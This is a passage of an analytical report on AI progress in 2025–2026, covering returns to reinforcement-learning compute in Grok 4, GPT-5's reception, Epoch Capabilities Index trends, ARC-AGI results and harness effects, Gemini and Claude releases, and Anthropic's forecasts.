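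The 7.8-point gain therefore includes the one-off benefit of teaching a model to reason, and the 5.9-point gain includes a change in model size. A fair comparison would use Grok 3 (Think), but it has no ECI score. DeepSeek's models allow a rough estimate, since its reasoning model R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3, the model it was built on. If Grok 3 gained as much from reasoning training, Grok 3 (Think) would score about 145.7, and the tenfold increase in RL would account for only 1.2 of the 7.8 points.

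That figure uses another company's gain, so it shows only how low the return could have been. The tenfold increase plausibly added about one to six points. The gain from o1 to o3, at most 4.4 points, falls within that range. If the sixfold efficiency gain came on top of the extra compute, each tenfold increase in *effective* compute added even less, at most about 3.3 points in the comparison with Grok 3 mini.

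### Why Grok 4 did not pull ahead

The simplest explanation is that additional RL compute brings weak returns. If Ba was right that xAI used ten times as much RL compute as any rival, the extra compute did not give Grok 4 a lead over o3 on the ECI. Several commentators drew this conclusion within days, and some then expected advanced AI to arrive later than they had forecast. Epoch AI also saw the result as another case of log-linear returns.

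Lambert rejected the stronger claim that gains from RL were running out. He thought the unlabelled chart could not support it, and he saw no sign that developers were near the top of the RL curve. The smooth rise on Humanity's Last Exam is consistent with his view, though returns may still have been low. The ECI figures do not rule out a return similar to OpenAI's.

A weak base model is a less convincing explanation. Musk did say xAI had built Grok 4 on version six of its foundation model and was already training version seven, mainly to fix poor image understanding. He described Grok 4 as "partially blind," and its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell when the test included questions with images. But the base was not small by 2025 standards. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's training compute is about five times its speculative estimate of GPT-5's total training compute.

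Grok 3 was also strong for a non-reasoning model. It scored 1.5 points above GPT-4.1 and almost ten above GPT-4o, the two candidates for o3's base model. xAI seems to have started from a model at least as good as OpenAI's and ended with similar performance. Shen and colleagues found in chess experiments that models with more pretraining data gained more from RL, which makes Grok 4's result more disappointing.

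The training tasks may have held Grok 4 back. *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes RL mainly on mathematics and coding problems, and xAI had only a few months to broaden the set. During the livestream, an xAI researcher called data a bottleneck because each problem had to be hard and come with a reliable signal of success, and suitable problems became scarcer as the model improved. Using ten times the compute on a limited set of problems would therefore not necessarily teach the model ten times as much.

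Early users' reports were consistent with narrow training. Lambert called Grok 4 "a bit benchmaxxed and overcooked," meaning too closely fitted to benchmarks, though he considered it a major technical achievement. On Yupp, where users vote on answers to their own questions, Grok 4 ranked 66th, below Grok 3. Mowshowitz judged that it did worse the further a task was from its RL training.

One exception is Vending-Bench, a long simulation of running a vending-machine business, which hardly resembles an exam. Grok 4 earned more than twice as much on it as Claude Opus 4. Narrow training also explains the complaints better than it explains the ECI score, because the index consists of benchmarks, and a model fitted to benchmarks should look better on it than in ordinary use.

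The remaining explanation is xAI's inexperience. Mowshowitz thought the company had probably rushed, increasing compute because it could, without a good plan for using it. He saw Grok 4 as somewhat bad news for RL scaling, but mostly as evidence about xAI. Josh You of Epoch AI similarly suggested that other labs were raising RL compute while improving their data and algorithms, and that xAI may have skipped ahead to more compute and got low returns as a result.

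Large labs spend heavily on finding good training recipes. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says developers want to be sure of their algorithms before committing to a large pretraining run. The same caution applies to RL, since Khatri and colleagues found that the recipe can change the maximum performance a run approaches. The bare answers at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also seem to reflect poor tuning, because one short prompt nearly doubled the score.

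xAI's advantage in RL compute did not become an advantage in capability, most plausibly because xAI used the compute poorly, including by training on too few suitable tasks. But the evidence cannot distinguish poor use of compute from low returns to RL in general, because xAI has published no comparison that changed only the RL compute.

### Later Grok models

At Grok 4's launch, xAI promised to keep scaling RL "to unprecedented levels." Its later models improved but fell further behind the frontier. The table compares each model's ECI score with the best score any developer had reached by that model's release.

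| Model | Release | ECI | Best score by then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.91 | 147.51 (o3-pro) | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.09 | 156.22 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.16 | 158.55 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 9.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.90 | 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) | 8.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.15 | 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) | 6.3 |

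xAI gained 9.2 points in the 13 months from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, or about 8.5 points a year, while the frontier gained 14 a year. Grok 4.6 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

This weakens the most pessimistic reading of Grok 4. Other developers' reasoning models kept improving quickly after July 2025, so the tie with o3 did not mark a general limit. Their progress also fits the view that the problem lay partly with xAI. But the later scores do not show how much RL contributed, because they come without matching figures for RL compute and the base model may have changed too. In 2026 Musk announced that xAI had finished training a new 1.5-trillion-parameter foundation model, with added data from the coding company Cursor, and that RL would begin within days.

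## GPT-5 and OpenAI's later models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four weeks after Grok 4. Its ECI score was almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models, but many people had expected a leap and called the release a letdown within hours.

### What people expected

The name GPT-5 raised expectations because people remembered how much better GPT-4 had been than GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), many had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

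Sam Altman encouraged these hopes. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI," meaning artificial general intelligence. Before GPT-5's launch he posted a still from the Star Wars film *Rogue One*, which drew almost six million views. He opened the launch livestream by comparing GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

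When OpenAI released GPT-5, the odds on Polymarket, a prediction market, that the company would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. More than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025), one researcher said the model was a disappointment only "relative to what people were expecting."

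### The critics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the fullest case against the release in *GPT-5*. He conceded that the model was "not a terrible model" and might be a moderate quantitative improvement, but he argued that it failed in the same ways as its predecessors. He wrote that it still broke the rules of chess, misjudged how the parts of an object fit together in images, and made things up. He also considered it barely better than Grok 4, then a month old, and noted that it did worse than Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

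Marcus's strongest point was that, by his count, companies had made dozens of attempts at a model of this level and all had run into the same problems. Poor execution could explain a failure at OpenAI alone, but a failure shared by so many well-funded teams suggests a fault in the method. Marcus thought the fault was that neural networks generalise poorly, handling problems like those in their training data but breaking down on unfamiliar ones. A new study from Arizona State University seemed to support him, describing chain-of-thought reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. He argued that more scaling would therefore not help and that researchers should build systems with explicit models of the world.

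Other writers took GPT-5's release as a sign of a general plateau. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport judged GPT-5 marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins wrote that progress was "slowing down to a crawl."

### On trend and still a disappointment

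GPT-5's ECI score is 150.00, and Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models was at 150.07 on GPT-5's release date. The score has no error interval because Epoch AI uses GPT-5 to fix the scale.

Epoch AI drew the line through 13 models, including GPT-5 and several later ones. But a line through only the five record-setting reasoning models that came before GPT-5, from o1-mini to o3-pro, gives about 150.5 for the same day. Anyone with those five scores could have predicted GPT-5's result to within half a point.

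The trend line rises steadily, but people judge a new model against the one they used before. GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3, which had come out less than four months earlier and was already more than a point above the line. Allowing for the uncertainty in o3's score, the gain was between about 1.5 and 4.7 points. By contrast, GPT-4 scored 13 points higher than the earliest version of GPT-3.5 in the index.

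GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, gaining 23.8 points in 29 months, but almost nine-tenths of that gain was already public when o3 came out. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using benchmarks that mattered in each period. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 would probably have seemed like the leap people expected.

This explanation does not explain why the petitioners wanted to return to a model that scored about 20 points less. They evidently valued something the index does not measure. They also may not have been getting the version that scored 150, because ChatGPT now used an automatic router to choose which version of GPT-5 answered each question. Marcus reported that users found the router "a mess." The choice of version can make a large difference. Of the models released the following spring, GPT-5.5 scored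 158.67 and the faster GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.56.

### A smaller training run

GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the old pattern of a hundredfold increase with each whole-numbered GPT model, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its total training compute is less than a tenth of that. Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

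Epoch AI explained the choice with rounded figures. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the later stage that includes RL, then the new reasoning techniques could match its performance with the same post-training and only $20 million of pretraining. That would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. A developer could then spend more on post-training and get a better model that still cost less to train than GPT-4.5.

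OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, which need more compute on a larger model. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding.

The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, most of it for experiments. It is also unclear whether a training run's total should include the compute of a larger model that wrote some of the training data.

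Epoch AI's analysis weakens Marcus's argument that GPT-5 showed scaling alone would not lead to AGI, because OpenAI had apparently not scaled up total training compute. GPT-5 is still indirect evidence about pretraining, since OpenAI had just tried a much larger pretrained model, GPT-4.5, which scored 137.63, and then chose to put its effort elsewhere.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much GPT-5 gained from additional reinforcement learning (RL), because the company has not disclosed how much RL compute it used. If OpenAI used ten times as much as for o3, the 2.9-point gain is the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute. The gain per tenfold increase would be 6.2 points if it used three times as much, and 1.5 points if it used a hundred times as much. These figures assume that nothing else changed, but the number of tokens the models used per answer did.

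### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

For three months after GPT-5's launch, the critics seemed to be right about OpenAI. The table compares OpenAI's later models with Epoch AI's trend line. The Pro versions use extra inference compute.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 150.07 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 152.44 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.63 | 153.88 |
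| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 154.96 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 157.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 158.23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 160.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.06 | 163.12 (extrapolated) |

GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 and more than four points below the trend line. A forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's releases in mid-November 2025 would have seen a plateau. Four weeks later, however, the standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 153.31, a gain of 3.7 points, and the Pro version returned to the trend line.

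Including the Pro models makes the series look slightly better than it was and makes GPT-5.6 Sol look like a step backward. Among the standard models, scores rose from 150.00 for GPT-5 to 156.49 for GPT-5.4, 158.67 for GPT-5.5 and 161.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain of 11 points in 11 months, or about 12 a year, is slightly slower than the frontier as a whole but twice the rate of the best models before reasoning training.

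OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute figures. Without those figures, the release cannot be used to refine estimates of returns on RL or to check Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

In the launch post, Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely by benchmark. Its score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench and from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, but by less than half a point on LifeSciBench. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks as the ECI does, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2.

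GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026 at 80% of GPT-6 Astra's price (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Epoch AI placed it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to saturation

Marcus had cited ARC-AGI-2 against GPT-5, and the benchmark's later history shows how misleading it can be to treat a low score as a sign of a limit on what models can do. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a visual transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule. People need no training to do this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, reports that each puzzle in the set was solved by at least two members of the public.

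| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 15.9% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | below Grok 4 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The o3 score comes from the paper by François Chollet and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, and the Gemini score comes from Google. The ECI rose steadily over these months, while ARC-AGI-2 scores stayed low, rose sharply and then flattened. The S-shaped curve behind the index predicts this pattern, and GPT-5 was still on the low, flat part of the curve.

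Costs also fell, although few of these scores have a published cost per task. The December 2024 preview of o3 cost over $1,000 per task on the original, easier ARC-AGI. In the 2025 contest, which limited the hardware entries could use, the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task.

A year later, the winning entry scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entrant's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model and four modest GPUs. Frieder credited many complementary choices in design, inference and training, including RL, rather than any single component. Even this fairly open account therefore does not isolate RL's contribution.

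The contest also shows that a high score does not require broad ability. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is more than twice Grok 4's score on a different set of puzzles, though the small model is clearly not more capable in general. The rise from 3% to 95.8% is strong evidence against a plateau on this kind of puzzle, but it overstates the growth in general capability.

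### ARC-AGI-3 and its test conditions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must explore, work out the goal and plan. R&D World reported that the best early score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and that GPT-5.4 scored near zero. Six months later, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

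That figure depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history in long games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter tests a model with the memory features its developer built.

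| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The adapter affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. In the standard harness, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run. ARC Prize paid its human testers far less, about $13 per attempted game.

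Both the model and the harness improved Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, and the model contributed more. Under the standard harness alone, the score rose eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in attributing the whole result to the setup. OpenAI's launch table made that reading easy, because it listed Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, apparently without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that preserving reasoning and condensing history tripled GPT-5.6's score, but tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, far below Astra's 99.9%.

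Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves for each level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than that on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models, even once models could finish the games. It called the result a "step-function change" but not AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

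### The plateau verdict a year later

The ECI frontier rose another 12.5 points between GPT-5's release and June 2026, at about the same pace as before, contradicting the claim that AI progress had stalled. That claim was based on a single release, judged against hopes that had little to do with the measured trend.

Marcus was more accurate about OpenAI's position. He doubted that GPT-5 would stay ahead for more than a couple of months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on the ECI in November 2025, a little over three months after GPT-5's release. OpenAI later regained the lead, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it in June 2026.

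Marcus's argument about generalisation is harder to settle. He said neural networks could not cope with the unfamiliar. Chollet's puzzles and games test that ability, and models now do well on them. Astra also built something like the explicit world models Marcus had called for. ARC Prize found that it described each game in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own, recording objects, rules and planned moves. When it could run code, it wrote small programs to model the game and search for a solution. Marcus could fairly reply that this supports his view that world models were missing, but it does not support his view that language models would fail to supply them. OpenAI has not described Astra's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how unfamiliar such games were to it.

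The gap between test scores and users' experience also persisted after GPT-5. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of Astra complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too soon and gave confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Mowshowitz found the feedback mostly negative and wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Altman, who had promised a PhD-level expert 15 months earlier, acknowledged that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make its models pleasant to work with.

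## Gemini and Claude releases from 2025 to 2026

Google and Anthropic each took the ECI lead from OpenAI, Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. Google did so with its general-purpose Gemini models, helped by what its researchers described as a large improvement in pretraining. Anthropic's Claude models were several points behind on the index in 2025, though Opus 4.5 set a record on METR's software tasks late that year. Anthropic also made unusually bold predictions with deadlines, one of which is only months away.

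### Scores against the trend line

The table compares the main releases with the trend line from Epoch AI, whose last two values are extrapolated.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | 145.1 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.02 | 147.1 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.97 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
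| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 154.98 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.61 | 157.7 | −3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 166 | 166.3 | −0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

The last two scores come from later versions of the index, and the top scores had drifted upward by then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, the same two models scored 169 and 166. If the last two scores also drifted upward by two or three points, Gemini 4 Argon was a little below the trend, and Fable 5.2 was three or four points above it instead of six.

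Google held the record twice in 2025, for 39 days in all. OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days, and GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro after 23.

Google also built Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Advanced versions produced Google's gold-medal results at the 2025 mathematical olympiad and the ICPC programming finals. Deep Think combines RL training with much more inference compute, and Epoch AI's index has no score for it, so it is hard to tell from those results how much the training and the extra compute each contributed.

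After Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google released only its smaller, cheaper Flash models for seven months. The best of them reached 157.12 in August 2026, more than five points behind Fable 5. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that the next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google released it publicly on 13 October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described it as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Argon scored about 11 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which brought Google roughly back to trend after it had seemed to stall.

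Gemini improved most on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it had been weakest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 57%, 53 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the firm's Intelligence Index, Argon scored 53, up from 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and level with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch table gave Astra 61.2, evidently from a different version of that index. Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task to match Astra, which used 27,000, so it relied more on inference compute.

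Google followed Argon with three more models in seven weeks. Despite Gemini 4's strong benchmark results, some users complained about its performance in real-world use, and Google disputed their complaints (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*).

### Pretraining and post-training in Gemini 3

Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed Gemini 3's performance to improvements in both pretraining and post-training, in a post that Kellogg reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He rejected "the popular belief that scaling is over" and said that the team had achieved a "drastic jump" in pretraining, with a difference between versions 2.5 and 3.0 "as big as we've ever seen." He called post-training "a total greenfield" with plenty of room for better algorithms.

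The claim comes from a Google executive promoting a Google product, and he gave no figures. But he was in a position to know, and the ECI scores fit his account. Google gained 9.0 points from Gemini 2.0 Pro to the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly from the one-off benefit of teaching the model to reason. It gained another 8.4 points from there to Gemini 3 Pro without that benefit, so the second gain must have had another source, and a better pretrained model is an obvious candidate.

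Crediting Gemini 3's improvement to RL alone is therefore wrong, and probably overstates the return on RL compute. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points above the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has not disclosed how much RL compute it used, but if it used ten times as much for Gemini 3 Pro, crediting RL with the whole gain would give a return of 7.2 points for that tenfold increase. If half of the gain came from pretraining, the return would be 3.6 points.

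The gain can't be split cleanly between pretraining and RL if better pretraining also made RL more effective, as it did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. Some of the gain would then exist only because Google improved both stages.

Outsiders have made conflicting guesses about whether Gemini 3 was larger than Gemini 2.5. Kellogg concluded that it was much larger, because open models with more parameters tend to answer more factual questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro was very accurate. Tunguz, a venture investor, wrote without citing a source that both models had one trillion parameters. Kellogg's method would also, oddly, imply that Argon is smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far less capable model from the previous generation, because Argon's accuracy on Artificial Analysis' factual test was five points lower.

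Vinyals's claim doesn't depend on who is right. Pretraining compute grows with the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so Google could have used more compute without enlarging the model. Google could also have improved the data or the training method.

### Claude behind on the index and ahead on software

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 on the ECI, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.06. The 90% intervals overlap slightly, but Opus 4 had similarly trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the trend line, which put Anthropic nearly four months behind the trend at 14 points a year.

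Results on METR's software tasks suggested the opposite. Epoch AI had used ECI scores to predict time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, according to Aigazine. METR measured about five hours for Opus 4.5, almost twice the prediction and the longest time horizon it had measured up to that point.

Ho and colleagues had found that Claude models did better on real software bugs than expected from their overall capability, and this pattern continued in Lee's September 2026 analysis. Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra by two points on the full index but led it 167 to 164 on the software-engineering version. Astra was well ahead in mathematics, with a record score of 170.

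Because of this difference in strengths, an early 2025 prediction that Anthropic would lead by the end of the year was wrong on the ECI but right, for a while, on long software tasks. Anthropic's lead in software has since narrowed. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 59 on a coding-agent index and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 58 each, and puts Neon's cost per task at less than half of Fable's.

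### The Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The company limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which it computes partly from internal benchmarks, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months.

The estimated acceleration depends on which model marks the start of the faster trend. If it starts at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's fit shows growth rising from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it starts at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but that estimate depends almost entirely on one model.

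The jump is much smaller on Epoch AI's scale. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside conversion that puts Mythos Preview at about 161, only a point or two above the trend line at the time. He had also heard that this figure was slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored the bottom of its scale to the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such an error could stretch the scale, but it would steepen the old and new trends equally, so it cannot explain the bend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's gives more weight to hard mathematics.

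A larger base model is the best supported of several explanations for the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, so Todd inferred that it was about five times larger. Leaked material described a new tier of models above Opus. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the company had trained the model with about 10²⁷ FLOP. He also speculated that larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause of the jump.

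Price is a poor guide to size, however. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic called it the most capable model it had ever trained, yet *Behold Mythos!* puts its price at around half that of Mythos Preview. Either Anthropic had, within two months, built a better model that was cheaper to run, or Mythos Preview's price reflected scarce computing capacity more than size. The figure of 10²⁷ FLOP, if correct, is also roughly in line with the industry's long-run growth in training compute.

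Epoch AI's scores for the rest of the Claude family give some independent support to the larger-model explanation. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the Opus line gained 7.8 points in six months, or about 15 a year, close to the usual rate. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, at twice the price, and scored 4.8 points more. That jump looks like the effect of a larger model on top of steady progress. But Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5 six weeks later, so the top tier soon lost most of its advantage.

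The claim that AI had sped up Anthropic's research attracted more attention, but the estimated speedup is too small to explain six months of progress in two months, which would require research to move three times as fast. In an informal survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that even this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. Greenblatt thought staff were closer to 1.6 times as productive, which Todd estimated would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

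Those figures describe work done with Mythos Preview. The models that could have helped create it were weaker, and staff estimated the median gain from Opus 4.6 at only twofold. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and reported that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance," but acknowledged that it could not publish the details that would prove this.

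Of the possible explanations, more RL has the least evidence for or against it. Anthropic has not disclosed RL compute for any of these models. The gains were strongest in coding and agent work, where RL should help most because a program can often check the result. Todd also considers whether models are acquiring general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that carry over to much longer tasks. If the base model did grow, the same RL may also have become more effective.

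None of the size or compute figures for these models comes from the developer:

| Outsider's guess | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro is much larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kellogg | accuracy on factual questions |
| Gemini 3 Pro has the same one trillion parameters | Tunguz | none given |
| Mythos Preview is about five times larger than Opus | Todd | price |
| Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train | Greenblatt | Anthropic's total compute supply |

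Todd favoured two mundane explanations: an unusually large training run, and a single data point that happened to be high as Anthropic caught up. The next releases supported his view. Opus 4.7, which arrived nine days after the Mythos announcement, returned to Anthropic's older trend, and Fable 5 then came within half a point of Epoch AI's line.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 revived the case for an acceleration. The model scored 174, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that AI's contribution to AI research could be speeding up progress but cautioned that this was just one data point. The score was almost exactly at the top of the 90% range for that date under Epoch AI's September trend, so it was unlikely but possible under that trend.

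Inference accounts for an unknown part of the result. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, but lists it as the most expensive of 73 models, at $26.54 per task. The model generated 275 million tokens during the evaluation, nearly four times the median. Anthropic charges less per token for it than for Fable 5.1, so an increase in model size alone is a less likely explanation than it was for Mythos Preview.

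### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months, around March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

The first part was wrong. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written that autumn, Greenblatt concluded that AI was not yet writing 90% of code, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. Even at Anthropic, which was using its own models heavily, he thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code that engineers added to the company's projects and a higher share of throwaway scripts. Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant, and if he meant the whole software industry's, his prediction was off by much more.

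The second part of Amodei's prediction is harder to grade because he hedged it with "may" and nobody publishes a consistent measure. AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs by December 2026, so he was right about the direction but expected it too early.

The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of what he was trying to convey. In autumn 2025, Anthropic employees estimated that Claude sped up their work by only 20% to 40%, even though it was writing a large share of the code. Engineers still had to decide what to build, check the results and fix the failures.

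### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic has stated its larger prediction with varying confidence. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In a March 2025 post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." The submission itself was more cautious about the date, saying that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027," but also said outright that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration," or before the end of January 2029. Greenblatt, who noticed the discrepancy, took the stronger "we expect" wording to mean a probability of about 50%. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly that view.

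The essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It would be able to use everything available to a person working remotely, including audio, video, a mouse and a keyboard. It would carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Its developer would be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

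Greenblatt turned this into tests that outsiders could apply. Powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, as well as remote scientific work in most fields and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as false. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

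He then worked backward from March 2027 to determine what would have to happen by each earlier date. He started from *AI 2027*, a forecasting group's scenario of very rapid AI progress, and shortened its timeline to 60% of the original length. He did this because Anthropic expected a similar outcome sooner and real models were already about four months behind the scenario.

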